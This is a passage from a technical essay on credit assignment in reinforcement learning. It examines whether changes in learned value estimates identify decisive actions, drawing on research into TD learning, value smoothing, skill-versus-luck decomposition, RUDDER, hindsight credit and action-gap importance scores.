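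Changes in value can also be misleading when the agent fails. If the prompt agent's controls jam for all 20 frames, its value stays at 0.8 for the first 12 and falls to −1 on the 13th. The value function assigns the whole loss of 1.8 to that frame, even though the agent did the same thing in each of the 12 before it. An even split would assign 0.09 to each of the 20 frames.

A measure can capture the joint effect of several actions by changing them all at once, as Grushin and colleagues do with runs of random actions, but the result then depends heavily on which actions replace the originals. If the agent in this example tosses a coin in every frame to decide whether to move or stay, it gets at least 8 moves out of 20 about 87% of the time and usually saves the point. With frames one-tenth as long, it needs 80 moves out of 200 and succeeds more than 99% of the time. Tallec and colleagues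 proved more generally that as time steps shrink, independent random choices average out and the agent moves as if it were following a steady blend of its actions. Here the blend is movement at half speed, which is fast enough. If the random choice also includes moving the wrong way, with equal chances for all three actions, the blend is no movement and the paddle hardly ever gets there.

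## What training a network does to neighbouring value estimates

Exact values barely change between steps, even without a network. Cheng and colleagues attribute the small changes to training, but their explanation adds something only if learned values change even less than exact ones.

TD learning, the standard way of training values by bootstrapping, often gets the differences in value between consecutive states right before it gets their overall level right. There are still partly valid reasons to expect a network to miss these small differences. Consecutive frames look alike, so a network tends to give them similar outputs. A squared-error loss barely penalises a small missed difference. Bootstrapping also ties each estimate to the next one, and an agent can learn a good policy from a crude value estimate.

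### Similar frames, similar outputs

Two consecutive frames of Pong differ by a few pixels. A network can give them very different values only if its output changes steeply between them, which gradient descent takes a long time to learn. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions determines the next state from the current one using its own random zigzag line with ten kinks. These rules are simple, but the exact action values are very jagged because each further step of looking ahead applies the zigzags again.

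A four-layer network trained by bootstrapping produced values that were much too smooth after 400 passes through the data. Training the same network directly on the exact values also produced overly smooth estimates, so bootstrapping wasn't the cause. A 12-layer network did no better, but training the original network for 2,000 passes gave a good fit.

The theory behind this treats a network's error as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In an idealised, very wide network, each wave shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate and λ falls quickly as the frequency rises. The network therefore learns broad features early and fine detail late. An agent that keeps changing its policy and gathering new data may never train for long enough to learn the detail. When Yang and colleagues added a first layer that turns the input into sine waves of many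 frequencies, the network fitted the toy problem in 400 passes. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) includes a similar example, a gridworld in which an ordinary network blurs together critical squares of high and low value. But the paper mostly uses such layers to bias networks towards smooth functions instead.

This is good evidence that networks oversmooth, but it concerns states that look alike, which may not be one step apart. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) give the example of a video game in which the agent walks through a door to the next level. The whole screen changes in one step, so a network could easily give the two frames different values. They expect closeness in appearance and closeness in time to coincide in most tasks.

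When neighbouring states have different true values, a network that makes their estimates too similar mainly distorts comparisons between actions. For example, two of the Pong states described earlier look nearly identical, but the paddle can still reach the ball in only one of them. A network that gives them similar values underestimates how much the choice of action matters.

### What the loss penalises

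Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, worth 0.80 and 0.82. A network that outputs 0.81 for both shows no difference between them, but its average squared error is only 0.0001. A network that outputs 0.90 and 0.92 gets the difference exactly right, but its average squared error is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

Direct fitting, also known as Monte Carlo regression, trains a network to minimise the error between its value estimate for each state and the return that the agent went on to collect. This error depends strongly on whether the estimates have the right overall level, and hardly at all on whether the small differences between neighbouring states are right.

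The level can also be very large. *Reward Centering* (2024) splits a discounted value into a constant shared by all states and a remainder that depends on the state. The constant is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 for the earlier agent that earns 1 on every step. Errors in estimating this constant can easily hide the small differences between actions, as with the large state values in Seaquest. The remedy is to subtract the average reward from every reward, which removes the constant.

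TD learning weighs these errors differently. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that for some policies the average TD update is a step of gradient descent on

γ × D + (1 − γ) × L

Here L is the average squared error in the values, and D is half the average squared error in the change of value from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99, D has 99 times the weight of L. In the two-state example, this reverses which mistake is worse:

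| Estimates (exact values 0.80 and 0.82) | Loss under direct fitting, apart from noise | Loss under TD at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

TD penalises missing a difference of 0.02 about twice as much as getting both values wrong by 0.1. If there is no discounting and the rewards are centred, L drops out and TD minimises the error in the estimated advantage of moving to each next state.

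The proof requires a reversible policy, which means that in the long run the agent moves from any state to its neighbour as often as it moves back. Random wandering in a maze can satisfy this, but a skilled agent heading for a goal does not. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, dropped this condition for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. They showed that the average TD update points towards the estimates TD converges to as well as the gradient of a loss of the same form does. Those estimates may still differ from the exact values. Neither proof covers an ordinary game-playing agent with a deep network, but they undermine the idea that TD training does little to make small differences in value accurate.

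### When errors leak through a wall

Bootstrapping moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). If the agent stores a separate number for every state, TD converges to the exact values, including any sharp changes, so bootstrapping alone doesn't make neighbouring values equal. But if a network gets one state's value wrong, the error enters the training targets of the states that lead to it.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, called this leakage propagation. Their agent moved randomly in steps of 20 units around two-dimensional maps of 400 by 300 units. The maps had walls and small circular areas that gave a reward of 30, and γ was 0.99. They trained small networks on 100 trajectories, some networks by TD and others by direct fitting. To get nearly exact values for comparison, they simulated 1,000 trajectories from every point on a grid and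 averaged the returns.

One map had two separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one. The exact value is 0 throughout the upper room, but positions just above and just below the wall have nearly the same coordinates. Direct fitting produced errors in a narrow strip along the wall. With temporal-difference (TD) learning, the errors spread much further, so the network overestimated the upper room and seemed to underestimate the lower one. On an S-shaped map, values from both sides leaked into the estimates for the middle corridor.

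Penedones and colleagues also worked out an example exactly. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, there are no rewards, and every state has a value of 0. The agent moves right with probability p, which is less than one half, and otherwise left. Suppose that the network is stuck with a wrong value α at state 0, as if it were next to a wall. Direct fitting would leave all the other states correct, but TD converges to α × bˢ at state s, where

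b = (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)) / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, b is about 0.956, so the estimate ten steps away is still wrong by 64% of α. With γ = 0.9, the error at that distance is only about 5% of α. As γ approaches 1, every state's estimate approaches α.

Ollivier's formula explains the result. L is smallest if all the other states have their correct value of 0. D is smallest if every state has the same wrong value, because the changes between states are then correct. TD reaches a compromise between the two, and a γ close to 1 gives more weight to correct changes than to correct values.

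Leakage blurs a sharp boundary, but the agent never steps across it. In the chain, the learned values even change from step to step where the exact values are constant. Penedones and colleagues note that a sudden change over time, such as the drop after collecting a reward, need not cause leakage if the observations before and after it look very different.

Leakage can again distort an importance score by distorting the comparison between actions. If the pit in the corridor looked much like s6, leakage could raise the pit's estimated value and make the decision at s5 seem less important than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) similarly argues that overestimating all action values equally might do no harm, but that uneven errors combined with bootstrapping spread wrong information about which states are better than others.

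To reduce leakage, Penedones and colleagues passed the position through a separate network that kept places far apart if the agent needed many steps to get from one to the other. They checked the idea with a representation designed by hand from their knowledge of the walls, which gave TD sharp boundaries and a much lower error. They then learned two representations from the trajectories alone, one from a classifier trained to judge how many steps separate two states and the other from predictions of the agent's average future position. Both reduced the error, though the classifier helped much less than the hand-made version. The position predictions had to be trained by direct fitting because TD would have introduced the same leakage. The researchers don't claim that either method would work on complex inputs such as video.

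### TD learns the overall level last

Lyle and colleagues studied the order in which TD learns the parts of a value function. They measured smoothness by what they call expected variation:

ρ(V) = Σ |V(s) − E[V(s′)]|

The sum runs over all states, and E[V(s′)] is the average value one step later. Because ρ measures closeness in time, it doesn't matter what the states look like. It also ignores rises and falls that cancel out, so the first four of the five squares in the earlier coin-toss example add nothing to ρ, although every toss changes the value by 1/6.

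The transition matrix is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values that is simply multiplied by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue, when each state's value is replaced by the average value one step later. A pattern that is the same everywhere has λ = 1, and one that flips its sign at every step has λ = −1. The expected variation of a pattern of a given size is proportional to 1 − λ, so patterns with λ near 1 are smooth.

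In most cases, a value function is a sum of such patterns. Lyle and colleagues showed that if the agent stores a separate number for each state and the policy stays fixed, TD shrinks the error in each pattern in proportion to

e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

At γ = 0.99, the rate 1 − γλ is 0.01 for the constant pattern and 1.99 for the alternating one. In the two-state example, the constant pattern is the average of the two estimates and the alternating pattern is the difference between them. TD therefore corrects the difference 199 times as fast as the average, whereas direct fitting corrects every pattern at the same rate.

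Gradient descent on a network learns smooth patterns first, but TD first learns the patterns that vary most from step to step and picks up the global structure late. A deep network trained by TD is subject to both tendencies, and there is no general formula for the outcome, so the network can't be assumed to oversmooth.

Yang and colleagues saw a hint of the second tendency in their toy problem. When they trained their sine-wave network with a target network (a delayed copy that supplies the estimates for bootstrapping), its estimates still had a large constant offset from the exact values. The offset disappeared when they removed the target network. It would not affect a score based on differences between states' values.

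### Networks that behave more like tables

If a network generalises strongly, an update at one frame also changes its estimates for similar frames. This effect, called interference, can be helpful or harmful. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured it on three Atari games by updating the network at one state and checking how much the error fell at states up to 30 steps earlier or later.

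When the training targets came from an already trained agent and stayed fixed, an update at one state also reduced the errors at neighbouring states, mainly those within ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, whose targets change as the network learns, this reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. When the targets in a further experiment on Ms. Pac-Man relied less on bootstrapping and more on actual rewards, updates at neighbouring states pulled the network in more similar directions.

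They suspect that the signs of the TD errors are partly responsible, and give a small example with no rewards and no discounting. Suppose the estimates along a trajectory are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each one is 1 below the next, so an update that raises them all together moves each towards its target. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that moves all the estimates together moves only half of them towards their targets. Training may reduce such conflicts by making the network treat neighbouring states more separately, almost as a table would.

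Lyle and colleagues found more evidence of this by recording how an update on each state changed the estimates for all the others. They summarised the results as the update rank, which is low if every update changes all the estimates in the same way and high if each update affects only its own state. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained networks had a higher update rank than randomly initialised ones. Without rewards, the rank stayed low. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, a separate value network also had a higher rank than networks trained on the policy, at least early in training.

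These results make it less likely that training simply makes neighbouring estimates similar, but they don't show that the estimates differ sharply. Even a table should hold nearly equal values for consecutive states if their exact values are nearly equal.

### How accurately TD estimates a difference

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compared how well TD and direct fitting estimate the difference between two states' values. Both methods used the same trajectories and stored a separate number for each state, so neither could blur different states' values together. In one experiment, each trajectory passed at random through successive layers of five states, collecting a random reward on every step. With 2,000 trajectories of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error for a starting state's value was about a fifth of direct fitting's. For the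 difference between two starting states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than direct fitting's. Direct fitting's error in the difference grew in proportion to trajectory length, while TD's stayed the same.

The paper illustrates TD's advantage over direct fitting with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors to each version click through to the same checkout page, and a few of those buy something. Direct fitting estimates each version's value from its own few sales. TD uses the visitors from all 100 versions to estimate the value of reaching the checkout, then multiplies this by each version's click rate. An error in the checkout estimate shifts every version's value in the same direction, so it distorts the comparison much less than separate errors would.

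How much TD helps depends on what they call the trajectory crossing time. Start one trajectory from each of the two states, and count the steps until one of them reaches a state that the other has also visited, even if the visits happen at different times. The crossing time, H, is the average of this count when the random trajectories are paired in the way that makes it smallest. With a large number n of trajectories, TD's mean squared error for the difference is at most about

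2σ²H / (np)

where σ² is the largest variance that a single step can add and p is the probability that a trajectory visits the less visited of the two states. The length of the episode doesn't appear.

Consecutive states are an especially favourable case for estimating differences in value with TD. If s always leads to s′, the crossing time is one step, and without discounting, TD's estimate of V(s) is its estimate of V(s′) plus the average reward between them. Any error in the estimate of V(s′) therefore cancels out of the difference. If the reward is always the same, the estimated change is exactly right even when both value estimates are wrong.

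TD helps less with decisive actions. In another experiment, trajectories from different starting states stayed apart for a set number of steps before meeting. TD's advantage shrank as that number grew and vanished when the trajectories met only at the end of the episode. In Pong, the trajectories after a save and a miss also don't meet before the point is over, so TD adds little accuracy for the choices that decide a point, although a large difference is also easier to detect.

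These results apply to tabular value estimates and large datasets. Cheikhi and Russo point out that if each state also recorded everything that had happened before it, trajectories would never cross and TD would lose its advantage. Video frames seldom repeat exactly, so a network has to pool data by treating similar frames alike, which may again blur the differences between their values.

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks that learn from half-trained targets. The analysis covers a specially constructed family of tasks with H stages (H is not the crossing time here) and observations described by d numbers. An imperfect estimate at a later stage already provides a useful training signal for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own. The part of the error due to incomplete training shrinks exponentially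 with K/(Hd), where K is the number of updates.

This guarantee allows for an unknown shift that is the same for every action, so it covers the differences between action values but not their overall level. We can't use it to determine whether networks smooth out changes between steps, because Li and colleagues used a separate network for each stage.

### A useful baseline can be flat

Cheng and colleagues are right that a value function can help a policy learn without being sharp. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if its return was higher than a baseline, usually the estimated value of the state, and less likely if it was lower. Because the action probabilities must add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every action's return changes how noisy the updates are but not their average.

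Suppose returns lie between 99 and 101, depending on the action. Without a baseline, every update is multiplied by about 100, and the resulting noise hides the small differences between actions. Subtracting a baseline of 100 leaves multipliers between −1 and 1, which removes most of the noise even though the baseline is the same in every state.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the value networks of two popular policy-gradient methods on simulated robots. The networks fitted their own training targets well, but in a walking task their estimates differed from actual returns by about 50%. The estimates were still useful, since agents trained without any baseline earned little more than a tenth as much reward.

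More accurate values would still have helped. Ilyas and colleagues found that a baseline much closer to the true values made the updates considerably less noisy. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) searched among slightly altered copies of the value network for one that fitted better, and the resulting policies earned higher returns. So policy-gradient training can work with flat values, but this doesn't mean that it produces them, because an error of 50% could come from a wrong level, missing differences or spurious jumps.

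### Learned changes against exact changes

None of these studies compares a deep network's step-to-step changes in value with the exact changes along an agent's trajectories. Penedones and colleagues come closest, but they report errors in the values across a map, and their agent moves at random. Ilyas and colleagues also measure errors in values rather than in the differences between them. Cheikhi and Russo measure errors in differences, but only for values stored in tables. The claim that training makes values flatter than they should be therefore remains untested in the setting where Cheng and colleagues made it.

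A direct test would save the simulator's state at consecutive steps, sample many rollouts (continuations of the game) from each one, and compare the changes in average return with the changes in the network's value estimates. If the network's changes were consistently smaller, training would be flattening the values, whereas if they were scattered around the changes measured from rollouts, the problem would be noise.

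The test would take many rollouts for a good agent. In the earlier example, where the agent wins 99% of its 1,000-step games, the return has a variance of 0.04 and the value typically changes by about 0.006 per step. Measuring one such change with a standard error of 0.003 would take nearly 9,000 rollouts from each of the two states, or roughly nine million for every step of one game.

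## What a change in value measures

Running those nine million rollouts would show how much the true value changed at every step of a game, but not which of the agent's choices mattered. A change in value combines the effect of the agent's action with the effect of chance, and it leaves out the effect of any behavior already included in the forecast.

### Skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected payoff, so we call the winner lucky.

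To separate skill from luck in general, Pan and Schölkopf divide each time step into two moves. The agent picks an action, and then an imaginary second player called "nature" picks the next state, with the probabilities set by the rules of the environment. The agent's move has an advantage, A(s,a), and so does nature's:

B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a]

B is how much better the new state is than the average state that this action leads to. If the state and the action determine the reward, the TD error is the sum of the two advantages, with nature's discounted by one step:

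δ = A(s,a) + γB(s,a,s′)

Since an episode's discounted TD errors add up to the return minus the value of the starting state, the return splits into the original forecast, the agent's skill and its luck:

G₀ = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ[A(sₜ,aₜ) + γB(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)]

In the Pong rally with the invented numbers, the forecast was 0.748 as the ball arrived, and moving up to save the ball raised it by 0.052 to 0.8. If the opponent then misses, the return is 1, and the remaining 0.2 counts as luck because the opponent is part of the environment. Luck gets almost four times as much credit as the save, although the opponent could not have missed if the agent hadn't made the save.

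"Skill" here measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average. Since A averages zero over the policy's choices, every agent's average skill is zero, however well it plays. For a perfect agent in a deterministic game, skill and luck are both zero on every step, and its ability is reflected only in V(s₀), the value of the starting state.

### Learning the two parts

Pan and Schölkopf fitted V, A and B together so that the two sides of the return equation matched as closely as possible on recorded play. They required A to average zero over the policy's actions and B to average zero over the possible next states. The requirement on B depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so they trained a separate network to sort transitions into 16 kinds and estimate how likely each kind was.

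They tested this on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games in which a single action tends to have larger consequences than in the originals. The agents learned partly from old play, in which they had often acted differently from their current policy. One version used the old returns without correction, another corrected them for skill, and a third corrected them for both skill and luck. These are the average scores over 20 runs, using stretches of 32 steps:

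| Game | Random transitions | No correction | Skill only | Skill and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | no | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | no | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 |
| Asterix | yes | 2 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | yes | 8 | 59 | 63 |
| Seaquest | yes | 4 | 822 | 1,225 |

Correcting for skill helped in every game, and correcting for luck helped further in the three games with random transitions. The luck correction also raised the score in Space Invaders, where transitions aren't random. Pan and Schölkopf think this is because the agent can't observe everything that affects the next state. "Luck" therefore includes anything the state leaves out. Correcting for luck increased training time from two hours per agent to about 15.

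The experiments show that the split helps agents learn, but they didn't test whether the learned advantages identify decisive steps. The full Atari games may have few such steps. Pan and Schölkopf note that actions there are so fine-grained that their advantages are generally close to zero, and they suggest this partly explains why uncorrected training works.

### An enemy appears in Seaquest

In the full version of Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) plots a trained network's value estimates over 30 frames of the game. The estimate jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen. It peaks just before the agent's torpedo hits the enemy, then falls back to roughly its original level after the enemy disappears.

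The earlier estimate should already have allowed for the enemies that turn up on average, so the jump at the start reflects the new information that one had come within reach. Nothing in the plot suggests that the agent caused this. The fall at the end is the usual drop after an agent collects a reward, and adding the reward back would remove much of it.

The agent's most obvious decision, to fire, comes between these two changes. If it nearly always fires at an enemy within reach, the value estimate already included most of the expected reward when the enemy appeared, so firing raised it little. To measure how much the shot mattered, we would need to know the expected return if the agent had held its fire.

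This plot also shows that learned values can change visibly within a few frames, though Mnih and colleagues presumably picked a segment that illustrated this well.

### Paying the agent for changes in the forecast

Some training methods use changes in a forecast as credit. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, predicts the return of the whole episode at every step. The agent then receives each change in the prediction as an immediate reward. If picking up a key raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.8, the agent receives 0.5 for that step. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the actual return, so the best policy stays the same.

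They proved that the ideal payment is the difference between two consecutive action values. They assume that there is no discounting and that all reward comes at the end, in which case the payment again consists of luck and skill:

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) = [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)] + [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

The first term on the right-hand side is the luck of arriving in the present state, and the second is the advantage of the present action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe such a reward as the information gained at that step for predicting the final outcome.

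A perfect agent in a deterministic environment provides no such information after its first action. The ideal scheme therefore gives it the entire return on the first step and nothing afterwards. In the corridor without discounting, the agent would receive 1 for leaving s0 and 0 for getting past the pit at s5.

This does no harm in training, since a perfect agent has nothing left to learn. RUDDER works well for agents that still make mistakes. It learned faster than every competing method on three artificial tasks, in which the agents chose at random 20% of the time. With RUDDER added, PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, learned faster on 32 of 52 Atari games and finished with a higher score on 29. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

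In one of the artificial tasks, an agent that visits a bomb on a grid has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 at the end, because its attempt to defuse the bomb may fail. Apart from some small rewards for movement, the visit is worth 500, and the random outcome then raises or lowers the value by 500. RUDDER puts this last change into the final correction, which also contains the network's prediction error. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to distinguish the two.

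### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how relevant each earlier action was to it. They compare two probabilities. One is π(a|s), the policy's probability of choosing the action. The other is h(a|s,z), the probability that the agent chose that action, given that the return turned out to be z. The credit for the action is

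c = 1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,z)

If the action made the outcome more likely, h is larger than π and the credit is positive. The action's advantage is the credit multiplied by the return, averaged over the outcomes that follow the action.

In the Pong rally, the agent wins 90% of the time after moving up, 80% after staying put and never after moving down. The credit for moving up in a rally that the agent wins depends heavily on its policy:

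| Policy | Probability of moving up | Probability of having moved up, given a win | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.333 | 0.529 | 0.370 |
| As in the original example | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.029 |
| Always moves up | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ball, the save and the consequences of a miss are the same in each row. The credit falls to zero because, when an agent always moves up, a win gives no new information about which action it took.

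If an agent always takes the same action in a state, that action gets zero credit, even if every alternative would have been disastrous. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret zero credit as meaning that other actions would have led to the same return, which is reasonable only if the agent sometimes chooses otherwise. A perfect agent in the corridor gets zero credit for going forward at s5, and also at s2, where waiting would have barely reduced its return.

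The method's own tests used agents that were still learning. In one, every state along a chain offered a shortcut to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary rollouts estimated the shortcut's advantage poorly. A version of the method that conditions on future states was more accurate, because it can use an episode to update the values of actions the agent didn't take. In another test, only the first decision mattered, and random rewards followed it. The same version handled this noise best because it can ignore rewards unrelated to the decision.

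Estimating h is difficult in practice. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original method trains an additional model to estimate it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the idea to language models and instead runs the model again with the outcome included in its input. A more accurate h wouldn't help with a perfectly reliable agent, however, because the quantity that the formula measures is zero for such an agent.

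A measure from information theory has the same property. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the distribution of returns after an action with the distribution under the policy as a whole. At s5 in the corridor, going forward scores 1 bit if the agent chooses by coin toss, 0.014 bits if it goes forward 99% of the time and 0 if it always does. Waiting scores 6.6 bits for the 99% agent. Arumugam and colleagues use the average of this score to identify tasks that are hard to learn, and they apply it to policies an agent might start with, before it consistently chooses the same actions.

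### Comparing the agent with a different policy

The problem with reliable agents goes away if the comparison is with a policy other than the agent's own. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the choice of comparison policy explicit. Its method takes a recorded episode, replaces some of the actions with those of a baseline policy, and simulates what would have happened. It repeats this for many combinations of steps and credits each action with its average contribution to the outcome.

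The method was applied to a 13-step solution of a small puzzle, in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When credit was measured against random actions, almost every step received a similar amount, because each one had to be right. Credit declined somewhat after the door, where even a random agent is increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. When the baseline was instead an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and moving around the first room shared the credit equally.

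The training baseline was the agent's own policy. With this baseline, a perfectly reliable agent would again receive zero credit, because every replacement action would match the original.

### When noise decides the ranking

The calculations so far have mostly used exact values. A change between two estimates also contains the difference between their errors. If both errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, then the standard deviation of that difference is

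σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose σ is 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the error in the change has a standard deviation of 0.028. The true change on an ordinary step in the corridor is only about 0.01, so with normally distributed errors the estimated change has the wrong sign 36% of the time. Consecutive estimates from the same network usually share much of their error, which makes the estimated change more accurate. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.009 and the sign is wrong 13% of the time.

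This is still far too noisy for ranking the perfect agent's steps. Around s5, the rises in value differ by only about 0.0001 from one step to the next. The noise is about 90 times as large, so the resulting order is close to random. A second network, trained from different starting weights, would probably rank the steps differently even if its value estimates were equally accurate. Ranking by TD error doesn't help, because the true TD errors are all zero, so every step would tie even with exact values.

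In a long episode, the noise also produces some large changes. Over 1,000 steps with an error of 0.028, the largest spurious rise is typically about 0.09. An agent that gets past the pit nine times in ten has a TD error of 0.096 when it succeeds, which would barely stand out from the noise.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly for this reason. An ordinary network predicts the return separately from each state, so its errors can create rewards at steps where the true expectation didn't change. The LSTM bases consecutive predictions on largely the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This probably works less well when the screen changes abruptly, and a spurious jump in the prediction could then easily look like an important event.

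Randomness in the returns causes a similar problem and has a similar remedy. In an example from Li, Lee and Bareinboim, a coin toss adds either 0 or 100 to the return, and the agent's action adds either 0 or 1. If we try each action once with separate tosses, the difference in return has a standard deviation of 71, which hides the action's effect. If both trials use the same toss, the difference is exactly 1. Their method needs a simulator to hold chance events fixed. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method with the same goal that doesn't need a simulator. It uses baselines that include information from later in the episode.

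Ranking steps by the level of V is less sensitive to noise, because levels differ much more than changes do. From s0 to s9 in the corridor, the perfect agent's value rises by 0.086, about three times the noise in a comparison of two independent estimates. But this ranking mostly measures how close the agent is to the reward. If a perfect agent plays a 1,000-step game with γ = 0.99 and a single reward at the end, the top 100 steps by value are the last 100, wherever the difficult decisions were. A more accurate network would reproduce this order more closely.

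### What changes in value are good for

As the corridor example showed, changes in value work well for finding the mistakes of a usually reliable agent. When the 99% agent waits at s5, the value falls by 0.951, more than 30 times the noise of 0.028. In a random environment, the advantage is a better measure than the whole TD error. Moving down in the Pong rally reduces the agent's expected return by 1.748. If the agent instead makes the save and then loses the point through bad luck, the value falls by 1.8, from 0.8 to −1, so a ranking by TD error would put the bad luck above the mistake of moving down.

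The luck term is itself useful for judging whether an agent deserved its result. Luck averages zero when computed exactly, so subtracting it from each game's return leaves an agent's average return unchanged. When luck accounts for much of the variation in returns, subtracting it allows a fair comparison of two agents over fewer games.

Values also show when an outcome became predictable, whether in a game or in a language model's written reasoning. In the earlier example where the paddle's controls jam, the value falls on the 13th frame, which is when the agent lost the point, although the cause of the loss began 12 frames earlier.

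Finally, a large TD error indicates that the forecast was wrong, which makes the step a good candidate for further training. Prioritized experience replay, a common technique, trains more often on steps with large TD errors, and RUDDER's training similarly favours episodes whose returns its network predicted badly. It doesn't matter here whether the agent's action or chance caused the error, because the network must be trained on both.

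## Measuring importance by gaps between action values

A change in value compares two moments of the same game, so it doesn't show the importance of a choice that the agent always gets right. Comparing the actions available at a single moment avoids this problem. At s5 in the corridor, going forward is worth 0.961 and waiting is worth 0, no matter how reliably the agent goes forward.

Researchers turn the gaps between action values into a score for each state in several ways. With only two actions, these scores always rank states in the same order, but with more actions the rankings can be completely different. The scores also depend on estimated values for actions that a good agent rarely takes, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

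### The main scores

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a trained agent can coach a beginner if it may suggest an action only a fixed number of times. One of their strategies saves the advice for states in which this score exceeds a threshold:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

This is the value of the best action available in s minus the value of the worst. Clouse had earlier used the formula as a rough measure of a learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor argue that it measures a state's importance if the values come from a fully trained teacher. They plotted this difference over typical episodes of two games. In Pac-Man, where one wrong turn can end the game, it peaked periodically. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. No single push wins or loses, but the difference still rose and fell during the episode.

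*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the same formula to choose which clips to show people, so the baseline of Cheng and colleagues, which ranked steps by V, did not test HIGHLIGHTS. The formula is still in use. *From Actions to Words* (2025) includes HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline in a user study, and *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes a similar gap as a way to label critical states before examining which neurons are active in those states.

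Other scores subtract something other than the worst action's value from the best action's value. The action gap subtracts the second-best value. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the unweighted average over all actions and call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. That difference is the lazy-gap with a uniformly random default policy.

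Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using action values. Under this definition, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is low, meaning that the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. This works only if training rewards the agent for acting randomly wherever that does little harm to its return. Without that reward, an agent may choose almost deterministically everywhere, which would make every state critical. Even with suitable training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment.

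Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the uncertainty of the return, G. They define a state's importance as the amount by which knowing the action reduces the variance of the return, which simplifies to the variance of the action values:

Var(G) − E[Var(G | a)] = Var(Q(s,a))

The answer depends on how much weight each action gets, and Karino and colleagues weight them all equally. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, consider weighting each action by the agent's probability of choosing it. In their example, a driver on an empty, straight road could always swerve into a wall, but the moment doesn't seem critical. They suggest that weighting by probability may be closer to human judgement.

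But weighting the variance by the agent's own policy brings back the problem with reliable agents. The weighted variance is the average squared advantage. At s5 the equally weighted variance is 0.231, while the weighted variance is 0.009 for an agent that goes forward 99% of the time and 0 for one that always does.

### One trap, or one way through

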